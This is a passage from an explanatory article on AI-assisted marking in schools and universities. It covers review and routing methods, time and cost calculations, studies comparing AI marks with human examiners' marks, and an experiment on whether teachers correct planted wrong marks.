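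A school that relies on full review can test the reviewers as well as the AI. It could include ten scripts with deliberately wrong marks and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct five, the right-hand column of the sample-size table applies to them. In a class of 150 with 3 wrong marks, a reviewer who misses half the errors has only an 87.5% chance of catching at least one, even after reading every script.

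### Marking in parallel

In parallel marking, the teacher decides on her own mark before she sees the AI's, so the AI can't influence her initial mark. A large difference between the two prompts another look, which also catches human mistakes, such as a skipped page. Jisc, which supports digital technology in UK colleges and universities, calls its version dual marking.

Comparing a teacher's marks with the AI's misses errors that both make, such as marking down plain prose, and errors too small to trigger a second look. Williamson adds that whoever resolves the differences must be able to weigh a human's likely mistakes against an AI's, and that someone should monitor whether certain groups of students are flagged more often.

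The effect of an AI error that a check misses depends on how the AI's mark is used. The 2012 ETS framework includes a version that uses the AI only for quality control, where the human mark stands unless the gap is large, in which case a second person marks the script. Other versions average the two marks or combine them with other weights. Suppose an AI gives every essay two marks too few out of 20, and a department reviews only gaps of three or more. If the teacher's marks are sound, the gap is always two, so no essay is reviewed. Students lose nothing if the AI is used only for quality control, but each loses one mark if the two marks are averaged.

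For 200 essays at five minutes each, the teacher still spends 1,000 minutes marking, and if 15% of the AI's marks differ enough from the teacher's to need another five-minute reading, someone spends 150 more. That is extra work for a department that marks everything once. A department where two people already mark every essay would save time, since their marking takes 2,000 minutes before they discuss any differences.

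Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, timed something close to this. In a university machine-learning course, 11 teaching assistants graded each answer, and only then did software show them an AI-drafted comment, on a randomly chosen half of the answers. Both the instructors and the assistants consulted beforehand had worried that graders would rely on the drafts too much, which is why the grading came first. (Four of the Michigan assistants, interviewed before their trial, also wanted to judge the essay before reading any AI suggestions.)

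The drafts added an average of 10.55 seconds per answer to the time spent after grading. In 3.9% of cases, the assistants said that after seeing the draft they would have given a lower grade. Over the 1,410 answers with drafts, that comes to about four extra hours for about 55 grades they would have lowered, or four and a half minutes for each one. That seems worthwhile, especially since students also got more written feedback. But the AI supplied comments rather than marks, and nobody established whether the lower grades would have been right. It was also easy for assistants to stop checking. One told Mahinpei and colleagues that they stopped reading the drafts towards the end of the semester, when the grading just had to get done.

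### Routing by the AI's confidence

Routing sends only some scripts to a human marker and keeps the AI's mark for the rest. Texas uses it in its state tests. A system can flag scripts for features such as unusual length, but the common method is to send a person every script for which the AI's confidence is below a threshold.

Choosing the threshold also takes human marking. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes a system by Funayama and colleagues that tested thresholds on a separate set of marked answers and picked one that kept the AI's errors within a set limit. Without marked answers, a teacher has to guess how often the AI is right when it reports 80% confidence.

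By design, nobody checks the scripts on which the AI is confident, so nobody finds out if it is confidently wrong. Williamson warns that an AI system's confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two differ when seven LLMs judged whether students' science answers met a criterion. It compared three measures of confidence: the model's own rating from 1 to 10, the probability it gave to its verdict, and how often five repeated runs agreed.

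The models were right about three-quarters of the time, but 86% of the confidence scores from the first two measures were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one correct and one incorrect judgement were compared at random, the model with the best-calibrated ratings gave the correct one the higher score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure.

Comparing repeated runs was no better as a check. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the judgements, but roughly a quarter of all judgements were wrong. Even if every split vote was an error, more than one in ten judgements must have been both unanimous and wrong.

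This reduces the work saved. To keep errors among the unreviewed judgements to 5%, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues could let at most 19.5% of judgements skip review, even in the best case they observed, so people would still have to mark about four-fifths. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system that adjusts its confidence scores and learns from teachers' corrections marked between 35% and 65% of short answers by itself at a QWK of 0.80 or more. That is a larger share, but the standard isn't comparable with a 5% error limit, and 0.80 is also the QWK at which the AI in the earlier worked example put 30 students in 100 in the wrong class.

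The company behind a commercial product claims larger savings. *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95.4% of the system's high-confidence grades are accurate, which means that about one in 22 is wrong. It also reports an average time saving of 65%, calculated from a formula that counts the time needed to re-mark every lower-confidence answer and the few wrong high-confidence ones, but no time for the high-confidence answers that are right. In practice, an instructor can't re-mark only the wrong high-confidence answers, because she doesn't know which they are until she has checked.

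Suppose the system marks 1,000 answers and is highly confident about 700, of which about 32 are wrong. The formula counts only the other 300 answers and the 32 errors as work for the instructor, a saving of about 67%. But to find all 32 errors, she would have to check all 700 answers, and if each check took as long as marking, she would save no time.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged answers as well. If 4.6% of them are marked wrongly, a sample of 64 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The instructor can expect to find only about three of the 32 errors, so the check doesn't directly help most of the affected students. It does let her estimate the error rate among answers that nobody would otherwise read. She can't get that estimate from the flagged answers, because those were harder for the AI to mark. If the rate is too high, she can raise the threshold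 or stop routing.

A sample can't settle the fairness problem Williamson raises. Some students get a human marker and others get the AI, and unless an exam question has a clear-cut answer, the two will in practice apply slightly different criteria. An exam board would need to show that dividing students this way doesn't disadvantage either group, and explain this to the public.

### Splitting the mark scheme

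A teacher can also divide the mark scheme so that the AI marks some criteria and she marks the others. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) suggests that AI comments on the more descriptive parts of a lab report may be useful for a first review, but that a teacher needs to check more carefully wherever the marker has to interpret equations, graphs, units or uncertainties, or relate one part of the report to another. For the war essay, the AI might similarly mark spelling and referencing while the teacher marks the argument.

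Splitting the criteria between the AI and the teacher puts the teacher's attention where the AI is likely to be weakest. But the teacher won't see errors on the criteria the AI marks, so a sample of those marks needs checking too. Williamson also warns of double-crediting. The AI might reward a precise account of the July Crisis under "knowledge", and the teacher might reward the same passage under "use of evidence". A single marker would probably notice that she was rewarding it twice.

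Splitting the criteria so that the AI marks half of them saves the teacher less than half the time, because the teacher still has to read the essay. If reading takes three minutes and marking each of four criteria takes another thirty seconds, giving two criteria to the AI cuts the teacher's time from five minutes to four.

### When AI marking saves time

Suppose a teacher has $N$ scripts. Marking one by hand takes $m$ minutes, reviewing an AI's mark takes $r$ minutes, and setting the system up takes $S$ minutes in total. Then

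$$\text{saving} = N(m - r) - S$$

Kapoor and Zhou (2026), describing their own assessment platform, Edhivo, assume that $m$ is 5 minutes and $r$ is 2.5. With 200 students and no set-up time, that would save 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. They tried Edhivo in a course with 36 graduate students, but mostly on short multiple-choice quizzes that didn't count towards grades, so the trial couldn't show how long a teacher needs to review a written answer.

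The saving for 200 scripts depends heavily on the two numbers that are easiest to underestimate:

| Review time per script | No set-up time | 250 minutes of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 500 minutes saved | 250 minutes saved |
| 4.5 minutes | 100 minutes saved | 150 minutes lost |

The teacher breaks even on time at $S/(m-r)$ scripts, where $S$ is the set-up time, $m$ is the time to mark a script by hand and $r$ is the time to review an AI-marked script. If set-up takes 250 minutes and marking takes 5 minutes per script, that is 100 scripts when a review takes 2.5 minutes and 500 when it takes 4.5. If a review takes as long as marking, the teacher never recovers the set-up time.

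*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that teaching assistants in the Michigan trial took about as long to mark with the AI's suggestions as without them. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, who each marked one assignment each way. The software logged the time between an assistant's first and last action on each essay. The assistants wrote more with the AI, about 286 words of feedback per essay instead of 157, so an assistant who wrote the usual amount might have saved some time. The Princeton researchers' experiment also found no time saving, and students again got more feedback. Teachers may be choosing to use the time they gain to write better comments, which is a benefit but doesn't reduce their working hours.

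The papers that report large savings didn't time both methods. Paz (2025), in *Evaluación híbrida docente-IA en proyectos académicos*, reports that GPT-4 cut the marking time for 33 hydraulics reports from 50 minutes each to 6, including 5 for human checking. After subtracting 12 minutes for calibrating the system, the total saving is 24 hours. But the 50 minutes is a benchmark rather than a measurement, and the 5 minutes is what Paz considered realistic given logged interactions. If following a student's hydraulic calculations really takes 50 minutes, a reviewer with 5 minutes can probably do little more than compare the AI's comments with a few passages.

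The formula's weakness is that it makes careless review look efficient. The history teacher who approved 120 marks in one evening had a very low $r$. A claimed time saving therefore means little without an estimate of the errors that remained. The two timed trials used GPT-4o and o4-mini, and newer models may well lower $r$ by giving teachers less to correct, but they won't reduce the time a person needs to read an essay.

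### Set-up, fees and records

Set-up time is easy to leave out because much of it comes before the first script. If two colleagues each mark thirty essays for an audit, at five minutes an essay, that takes 300 minutes, already more than the 250 in the table. Reusing the essays in later tests spreads that time across them, but each new question needs a new set of marked essays.

The mark scheme may also need work. While building and testing their tool, the FeedbackWriter team met the course instructor weekly for four months and rewrote criteria that had been clear enough for people. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why a particular economic loss exists and to mention that it is large. A teacher who adopts a finished product won't need four months, but she will still find that her mark scheme relies on things she never wrote down.

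A comparison with manual marking should count only the extra set-up that the AI requires, because careful manual marking needs preparation too. In the course described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the instructor and a teaching assistant together marked about the first twenty answers to each question. They logged unusual solutions so that similar ones later got the same points, and the instructor did a brief audit at the end. A department that already marks this way has much of what it needs to test an AI.

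Computing costs are tiny by comparison. Kapoor and Zhou estimate that marking a ten-question assessment for 200 students costs about $0.55 in model fees. A licence for a marking product costs more because the vendor also has to pay for development and support. The simplest way to compare the licence fee with the time saved is to convert the fee into staff time. If a school pays £600 a year and an hour of a teacher's time costs £30, the fee is equivalent to 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. That is more than twice the saving in the Edhivo example, so the school would need to use the product for several classes or assignments to recover the fee.

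Nobody can reconstruct a disputed mark without records. Paz exported 1,679 conversations with the AI, containing more than 30,000 messages, into a database from which an auditor can retrace any part of the marking. That is a lot for 33 reports and 12 minutes of calibration, so either much of it concerned other work or the set-up took longer than the time balance allows. The balance doesn't include the time spent building the database.

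Most departments can manage by recording only the AI's mark, the final mark, who reviewed it, how long the review took and what changed. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which is about checking AI-written study materials rather than marks, recommends logging the time and changes for each item so that staff can notice a decline in checking before it affects students. It also recommends counting the checking in staff workloads, because otherwise it can become unpaid work for graduate tutors on insecure contracts. This problem is likely to be worse in marking, because reviewing every essay takes twice as long when there are twice as many students, whereas a set of study notes is checked once for the whole course.

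## Studies that compare AI marks with human marks

Much of the evidence on the accuracy of AI marking comes from studies in which researchers take work that people have marked, have an AI mark it separately, and compare the two sets of marks. Agreement ranges from hardly any to nearly as close as that between two human markers, depending on the task, the mark scheme and the model.

### Psychology essays from three universities

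OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, describes a comparison of AI and human marks on long essays. Deborah Talmi, a psychologist at Cambridge, leads the project, for which 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan volunteered 761 psychology essays they had submitted for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the essays out of 100 and compared the results with the official marks.

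The researchers tested 27 versions of the instructions for each model. The versions varied in how much of the mark scheme they included, whether they gave the usual distribution of marks, and whether they asked for the essay to be marked as a whole, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a grade band first. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to pick the best version for each model, then combined the three models' marks in a weighted average. The published figures cover all 761 essays, including that fifth, so they may slightly overstate the AI's performance.

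| University | Essays | Written as | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | A mixture | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The five bands are first (70 and above), upper second (from 60), lower second (from 50), third (from 40) and fail. The University of Cambridge's press release *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* puts the rate of matching bands at around half, which is the average of the three universities' rates. Across all the essays, the rate is about 44%, because three-fifths of them came from Manchester Metropolitan.

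The Cambridge essays had the narrowest range of marks and the Manchester essays the widest, and the researchers suspect that this explains the difference between the universities' figures. An AI that gave every essay 64 would match the human marker's band 60% of the time at a university where 60% of essays were upper seconds, and 35% of the time at one where 35% were, without telling good essays from bad at either. The figures don't rank the universities or show that AI marking is safe at Cambridge and unsafe in Manchester.

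The range of marks probably isn't the whole explanation. A narrow range usually lowers correlations, because the markers' errors are then large compared with the real differences between essays, yet Cambridge also had the highest QWK. Exam essays and coursework differ in other ways too. For example, students had more time to polish their coursework, and some may have used AI to do it, which would make fluent prose a worse guide to the quality of the argument. The data can't separate this effect from differences in modules, mark schemes or local marking habits. OpRaise therefore recommends that each university test a product on its own students' work.

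It is also hard to say how bad 35% or 63% is, because there is no figure for how often two human examiners would have agreed on these essays. The researchers had only the final official marks, after each university had checked (moderated) them. They judge the Cambridge QWK to be close to what they would expect from two human markers and the other two QWKs to be lower, but they base this on what is typical of essay marking elsewhere.

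All three models gave marks too close to the middle. On average, each scored an essay with an official mark of 75 several points lower and an essay with a 50 several points higher. The researchers included instructions meant to prevent this, but even the best instructions did not prevent it. Averaging the models' marks didn't help either, since all three erred in the same direction.

OpRaise concludes that the AI is least accurate at the boundaries where accuracy matters most, between a first and an upper second and between a pass and a fail. If an essay worth 75 loses six marks, it is no longer a first. AI and human marks matched on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s, so an essay near the boundary at 60 was about as likely to gain marks as to lose them, though individual essays could still land on the wrong side.

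The AI marks also tended to be higher for essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. These relationships were small, with the largest, for range of vocabulary, being small to medium. The human marks had almost no relationship with the same features. This doesn't prove that adding words would raise an essay's mark, because longer essays may differ in other ways.

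A second AI was a poor substitute for a second human marker. Every pair of models agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) above 0.74, while the combined AI mark agreed with the human mark at only 0.33 to 0.61. If a teacher checks Claude's mark by asking Gemini, the two will often agree, sometimes because they share a fault. However, all three models put an essay in the same band only 56% of the time.

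The project also ran focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants struggled to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length, although the AI's feedback was normally three to eight times longer than a human's. They were more willing to accept differences between human markers than between a human and an AI, and some students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. Twenty-five people are too few to represent three universities, but their objections weren't only about accuracy, so a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

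### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a similar pattern in another subject. The team, from Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne, chose 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450, aiming for a wide range of marks. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks into an overall mark using the original weightings.

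They tried four ways of prompting each model. In the first, they gave it an essay and the mark scheme. In the second, they gave it the same material but submitted the essays one after another in a single chat. The other two added human marks as context, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

The human marks averaged 66.1. The AI averages ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. The single-chat method gave the highest averages with both models and the narrowest spread of marks. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models were recalibrating themselves as they went along, but they didn't test this. The single-chat result matters because many teachers would probably start by pasting a class's essays into one conversation.

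Adding human marks and feedback to the chat helped only modestly and inconsistently. The researchers didn't fine-tune either model, although the paper's title includes the word "trained". Their results are therefore weak evidence about scoring engines that developers have trained on hundreds of marked scripts.

The study's most quoted number, a 40-mark gap between the AI and human marks, is for a single criterion, "Organisation". Times Higher Education wrongly reports it as the gap between the grades for an essay. The AI's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, which is still enough to move an essay down or up by two degree classes. The class average hid most of this because errors on different criteria and different essays partly cancelled out.

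In both studies, the AI's marks for the same essay varied far less when the marking was repeated than they differed from the human marker's. When Kay and colleagues had the models mark 15 essays five times each, the overall marks typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 for ChatGPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1. OpRaise, which re-marked 100 essays over five days, got identical marks at least 98% of the time from Claude and Gemini and 84% of the time from GPT-5.4. Part of the difference may be that OpRaise connected to the models directly and set their randomness to zero, while Kay and colleagues used the ordinary web interface, as a teacher would.

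Only one academic marked each of these essays, so there is no figure for how closely human markers agree on them. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies use a consensus of several markers.

### How much of the pull to the middle comes from the AI

Both studies probably overstate central tendency bias because neither used a second human marker. An essay that gets 75 from one examiner is often a good essay that also had some luck, such as the examiner being generous or liking the topic. A second examiner would tend to give it a lower mark, and would tend to give a higher mark to an essay that got 50 from the first.

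The expected size of this effect is easy to work out. If two examiners' marks have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, and a correlation of $\rho$, then the second examiner's expected mark for an essay that the first marked at $h$ is

$$\mu + \rho\,(h - \mu)$$

If the average mark is 62 and the correlation between two examiners' marks is 0.6, an essay that the first examiner gave 75 would get about 70 from the second, and an essay given 50 would get about 55. Marks therefore also move "several points" towards the middle when both examiners are human.

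The spread of the marks is better evidence. OpRaise gives each model a compression score, where 1.0 means its marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham ones. Random error adds to the spread of human marks, so even a perfect marker would score below 1.0. If the score is a ratio of standard deviations, a perfect marker would get $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two examiners' marks. That is about 0.77 when $\rho$ is 0.6. Claude's 0.82 is therefore not a sign of a fault on its own, but Gemini's 0.47 almost certainly is, because a perfect marker would score that low only if $\rho$ were about 0.22.

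The bioscience result is also too large to be an artefact. In the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted, a weak essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 marks more from the AI (roughly 66), and an excellent one with a human mark of 80 would get about 13 fewer (roughly 67). Kay and colleagues write that the AI may broadly recognise better and weaker essays, but a difference of one mark shows very little recognition. The model pools both versions of ChatGPT and all the prompting methods, so the best combination may have done better.

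The pattern doesn't hold in every study either. Kay and colleagues cite Yavuz and colleagues, who found that AI and human marks agreed more closely on weak English essays than on average or good ones, and Usher and Faraon, who found the closest agreement on the best student projects. A department has to check its own results to know which students an AI would mark least accurately.

### Mathematics answers

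Marking a mathematics exam requires judgement, because much of the credit is for reasoning and a marker has to decide how much a flawed argument deserves. AI and human marks may therefore agree no more closely than in other subjects, even though answers in mathematics are right or wrong.

Libnanews (2026) describes a study by Hasan Fehmi Özdemir, published on 28 October 2026, that used answers from 196 pupils in Şırnak, in south-eastern Turkey. Three teachers and four AI tools (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek) marked exercises that required mathematical reasoning. The tools had the mark scheme but no marked examples. They reproduced some of the overall ranking of the pupils, but matched the teachers' marks exactly only about three times in ten. Some tools also credited pupils with reasoning that wasn't in their answers, and marks changed when the same scripts were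 marked again.

Libnanews rightly points out that this doesn't mean seven in ten marks were wrong, because the teachers could also have disagreed with each other. It doesn't report how often the three teachers disagreed, which is the figure readers most need.

Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics. The researchers first told the models to require explicit evidence and complete justification. This made the marking too harsh, so they wrote more lenient instructions that gave credit for valid ideas even if the notation or wording was imperfect.

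| Model | Average error in exam total, strict instructions | Liberal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 |

Every model's marks moved closer to the human marks, but that doesn't mean the models judged the students better. Gemini's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. An instructor can use one sentence to make an AI more generous and get the class average about right, yet the AI may still rank the students in the wrong order. The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the liberal approach after seeing how the strict one compared on this exam. They measured only how closely each model matched the human mark, not how closely human markers matched each other.

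LLMs can evidently solve problems well and still mark answers to them inaccurately. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *RealMath-Eval* that LLMs are nearly perfect at high-school mathematics, yet the leading models they tested on 224 real exam answers had a mean squared error of about 2.96 against expert marks. The square root of that is about 1.7 marks, which is serious on a five-mark question but less so on a twenty-mark one.

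Other studies report better results. *Can we use GPT-4 as a mathematics evaluator in education?* reports high consistency in most cases between GPT-4 and three human experts on 4,180 open-ended answers from 380 sixth-grade pupils, even though GPT-4 is older than any of the models in the Turkish study. In *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses*, Song, Oh and Kim found substantial to almost perfect agreement between their system and calibrated raters on questions from Advanced Placement Calculus, a course American students take for university credit. The system worked from images of the handwriting, without first converting it to text. These results suggest that the subject alone doesn't determine how closely AI and human marks agree. Calibrated raters have agreed on how to apply the mark scheme, so their marks give an AI a more consistent target than those of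 three teachers who may each read the scheme differently.

### Short answers and checklists

Some of the closest agreement comes from short answers with precise marking rules. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) used 902 answers by medical students at Sorbonne University to 12 questions on liver and digestive diseases. Each answer could get 0, 0.5 or 1. Three doctors marked every answer separately, and then again at least three months later, so this study has the human agreement figures that the essay studies lack. Pairs of doctors agreed at a QWK of 0.90 to 0.92, and each doctor agreed with their own earlier marks at 0.85 to 0.98.

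Each model marked the answers using the question, sample answers, the scoring rules and any guidance the human markers had. The researchers then compared its marks with the majority verdict of the doctors:

| Model | QWK with the doctors' majority |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88–0.90 |
| GPT-4o3 (presumably OpenAI's o3) | 0.82–0.89 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.77–0.79 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.56–0.63 |
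| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29–0.31 |

Sidali and colleagues call the top two models near-human, which slightly overstates their performance. They compared the doctors with one another but the models with the doctors' majority mark, the uneven comparison Uto warns about. If the majority mark is treated as an average of the three doctors' marks, Uto's formula implies that a fourth, equally reliable doctor would reach about 0.94 against it, so Claude was close to a human marker but a little worse.

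The range in the table matters more to a teacher. With the same answers and marking rules, one model was nearly as good as a doctor and another was close to useless. The newest model, GPT-5, came third. The two best models did worst on four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least. This differs from Hardy's finding that some tasks easy for human scorers were the hardest for LLMs. It suggests that the wording of the questions or the marking rules was part of the problem in this exam. Rewriting those questions would help the human markers as well.

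Two studies of medical interviews suggest that the kind of judgement matters at least as much as the model. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* reports on transcripts of students taking a patient's history. The marker checked each transcript for 55 items on a checklist. ChatGPT and Gemini each agreed with the human reviewer at a kappa of 0.89 (a statistic that allows for chance, like QWK, but treats all disagreements alike). There was only one human reviewer, so the study has no figure for agreement between humans.

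In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro rated transcripts of Japanese trainee doctors' interviews on six-point scales. Their ratings agreed poorly with the educators' consensus. On patient management, GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.93 and the educators' was 5.20. The educators may have been judging what one can expect of a supervised beginner, while the models applied the descriptors literally. This is a guess, because nobody asked the models for their reasons. The educators also gave almost everyone a high rating, which left little variation for the models to match. Still, there is much less room for disagreement about whether a student asked about allergies than about how well she managed the patient.

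The same contrast appears in younger children's work. In *Can artificial intelligence read our handwriting?*, ChatGPT's scores for primary pupils' copying, dictation and free writing correlated with human scores at 0.71 to 0.80. Its total scores didn't differ significantly from the human totals, but its scores for free writing did.

A detailed mark scheme seems to be necessary for agreement this close. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented in April 2026, reports that GPT-4o scored school students' evaluations of scientific evidence at a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 when it had a scoring guide and sample answers. Kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers took the context out of the prompts and also removed human oversight. Because they changed both at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

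### Differences between groups of students

The best-known study of bias between groups is the GPT-4o test by Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang at ETS, which education reporter Jill Barshay describes in her FutureEd column *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*. GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Trained raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o had information about the students' ethnicity.

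GPT-4o gave an average mark of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human raters. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters.

Central tendency bias could account for some of the extra penalty. Asian American students had the highest scores, and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. It awarded three sixes, while the human raters awarded 732. Going by the rounded averages, Asian American students scored 0.6 points above the overall average with the human raters and 0.4 above it with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o shrank every student's distance from the average by a third, Asian American students would average the same 3.2 they actually got, even if their writing style had no effect on their marks.

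But compression would also produce a smaller gap for any group with a lower average. The gaps for white, Black and Hispanic students were about the same, so compression can't be the full explanation unless those groups had very similar averages. Knowing the cause would help whoever has to fix the system, but it makes less difference to the students who lost marks.

The direction of bias varies between systems. FutureEd mentions that e-rater, the older ETS engine, tended to overmark test-takers from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters recognised as off-topic. A system built on BERT in 2021 also gave Asian Americans higher marks than human raters did. So a department can't assume that a current model shares GPT-4o's bias or is unbiased.

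OpRaise warns that some students may be affected more than others, but it doesn't compare groups. Its findings on vocabulary and sentence complexity suggest looking first at students writing in a second language. They may use a narrower range of words and simpler sentences, and an AI that rewards varied vocabulary and complex sentences could undermark them even when the mark scheme doesn't mention style.

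### Which mark was right

The human–human figure is missing from most of these comparisons, including all the ones on long essays.

| Work | Models | AI compared with human marks | Two humans on the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 761 psychology essays | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, combined | QWK 0.33–0.61 | No figure |
| 50 bioscience essays | ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | From 24 marks lower to 21 higher | One marker per essay |
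| Mathematics answers by 196 Turkish pupils | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, DeepSeek | Same mark about 3 times in 10 | Three teachers, but no figure in the press account |
| About 28 discrete mathematics exams | Six, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correlation of totals 0.58 at best | Not among the paper's measures |
| 902 short medical answers | Claude Sonnet 4 (best of six) | QWK 0.88–0.90 | QWK 0.90–0.92 |
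| Medical history checklists | ChatGPT, Gemini | Kappa 0.89 | One reviewer |
| 13,121 American school essays | GPT-4o | 0.9 points lower on average | No figure in the press account |

Several of these models are out of date, but the data-science comparison from November 2026 included newer ones, such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and still found large gaps between AI and human marks. A new release may therefore not agree with human markers, even if it is better at other things.

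Even a complete set of figures wouldn't establish which mark was right. If an examiner gave an essay 75 and the AI gave it 62, the study records an AI error of 13 marks, even though the examiner may have been generous. Using more human markers makes the standard steadier, but the comparison still can't show the AI marking better than they do. If all three Sorbonne doctors overlooked a valid synonym and Claude accepted it, the disagreement counted against Claude.

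A follow-up study could settle some of these cases. Researchers could take the essays with the largest disagreements, mix in some where the marks agreed, and have a new panel mark them all without knowing anyone else's marks. If the panel's marks were closer to 62 than to 75 on many of the disputed essays, the examiners' marks would need explaining. This would take far less marking than having a second person mark every essay, and OpRaise's advisory board already treats large disagreements as a reason for a person to look again.

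Comparison studies also leave out the teacher who has to act on the AI's mark. In the essay studies, the examiners finished marking before the AI started, so its marks couldn't have anchored theirs. An AI mark that is 40 points out lowers an agreement statistic far more than one that is 5 points out, but a teacher may be more likely to miss the smaller error and pass it on to the student.

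## Experiments on whether teachers correct wrong AI marks

To test whether teachers pass on an AI's errors, researchers show them a piece of work with a mark known to be wrong, say that an AI gave it, and see what mark the teachers give. They tell other teachers, chosen at random, that the same mark came from a person, to see whether the AI makes a difference. In the largest experiment of this kind, the teachers' own marks were often far from the right one, whether they thought an AI or a person had marked the work. When the mark they were shown was too harsh, their own marks were somewhat further off if they thought it came from an AI.

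### Five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) surveyed 1,339 teachers from ordinary day schools across Greece online. The teachers were about 50 years old on average and had taught for about 20 years. The survey typically took seven minutes and earned a charity €0.50.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise in her own subject, marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. About half of the teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, which should have earned 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct part, which should have earned 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Only this label differed between the colleague and algorithm groups, and no AI had marked anything. The researchers had written the errors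 with help from a small group of specialists, after checking that ChatGPT-4o made similar ones.

The teacher then gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one:

$$\text{gap} = |\,\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}\,|$$

A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who gave the right mark had a gap of 0.

| Planted mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
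|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

### How much the AI label mattered

The paper's headline result is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the estimated effect, 0.30, divided by the average gap under the colleague's label. The two averages in the table differ by 0.20, or 14%. The estimate is larger because it comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties, ages and other characteristics, which can differ between groups by chance. Adjusting for subject and county alone gives 0.26. Adjustment is legitimate, and all three differences lie well within the interval, but the true increase could easily be half the reported 22%.

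On average, teachers' final marks were still about half of the planted three points away from the right mark in the harsh case, and nearly two-thirds in the generous one. The difference between the labels was small compared with the errors that remained under both. If every teacher in the harsh case had either restored the 8 or left the 5 alone, the averages would mean that 46% left the mark when it was labelled as a colleague's and 53% when it was labelled as the AI's, though the real marks were more varied than that.

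The experiment doesn't establish that teachers are poor at correcting any mark they have already seen, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given the four-fifths-correct answer a 7 anyway because they thought the missing part mattered more than the others. Others might never give a 2 to a student who got something right. These habits would produce a gap even without deference, which here means leaving an AI mark in place when the teacher's own reading of the work would have led to a different one. The habits should be equally common under both labels, so the comparison between labels is still valid, but the effect of seeing a suggestion at all is unknown.

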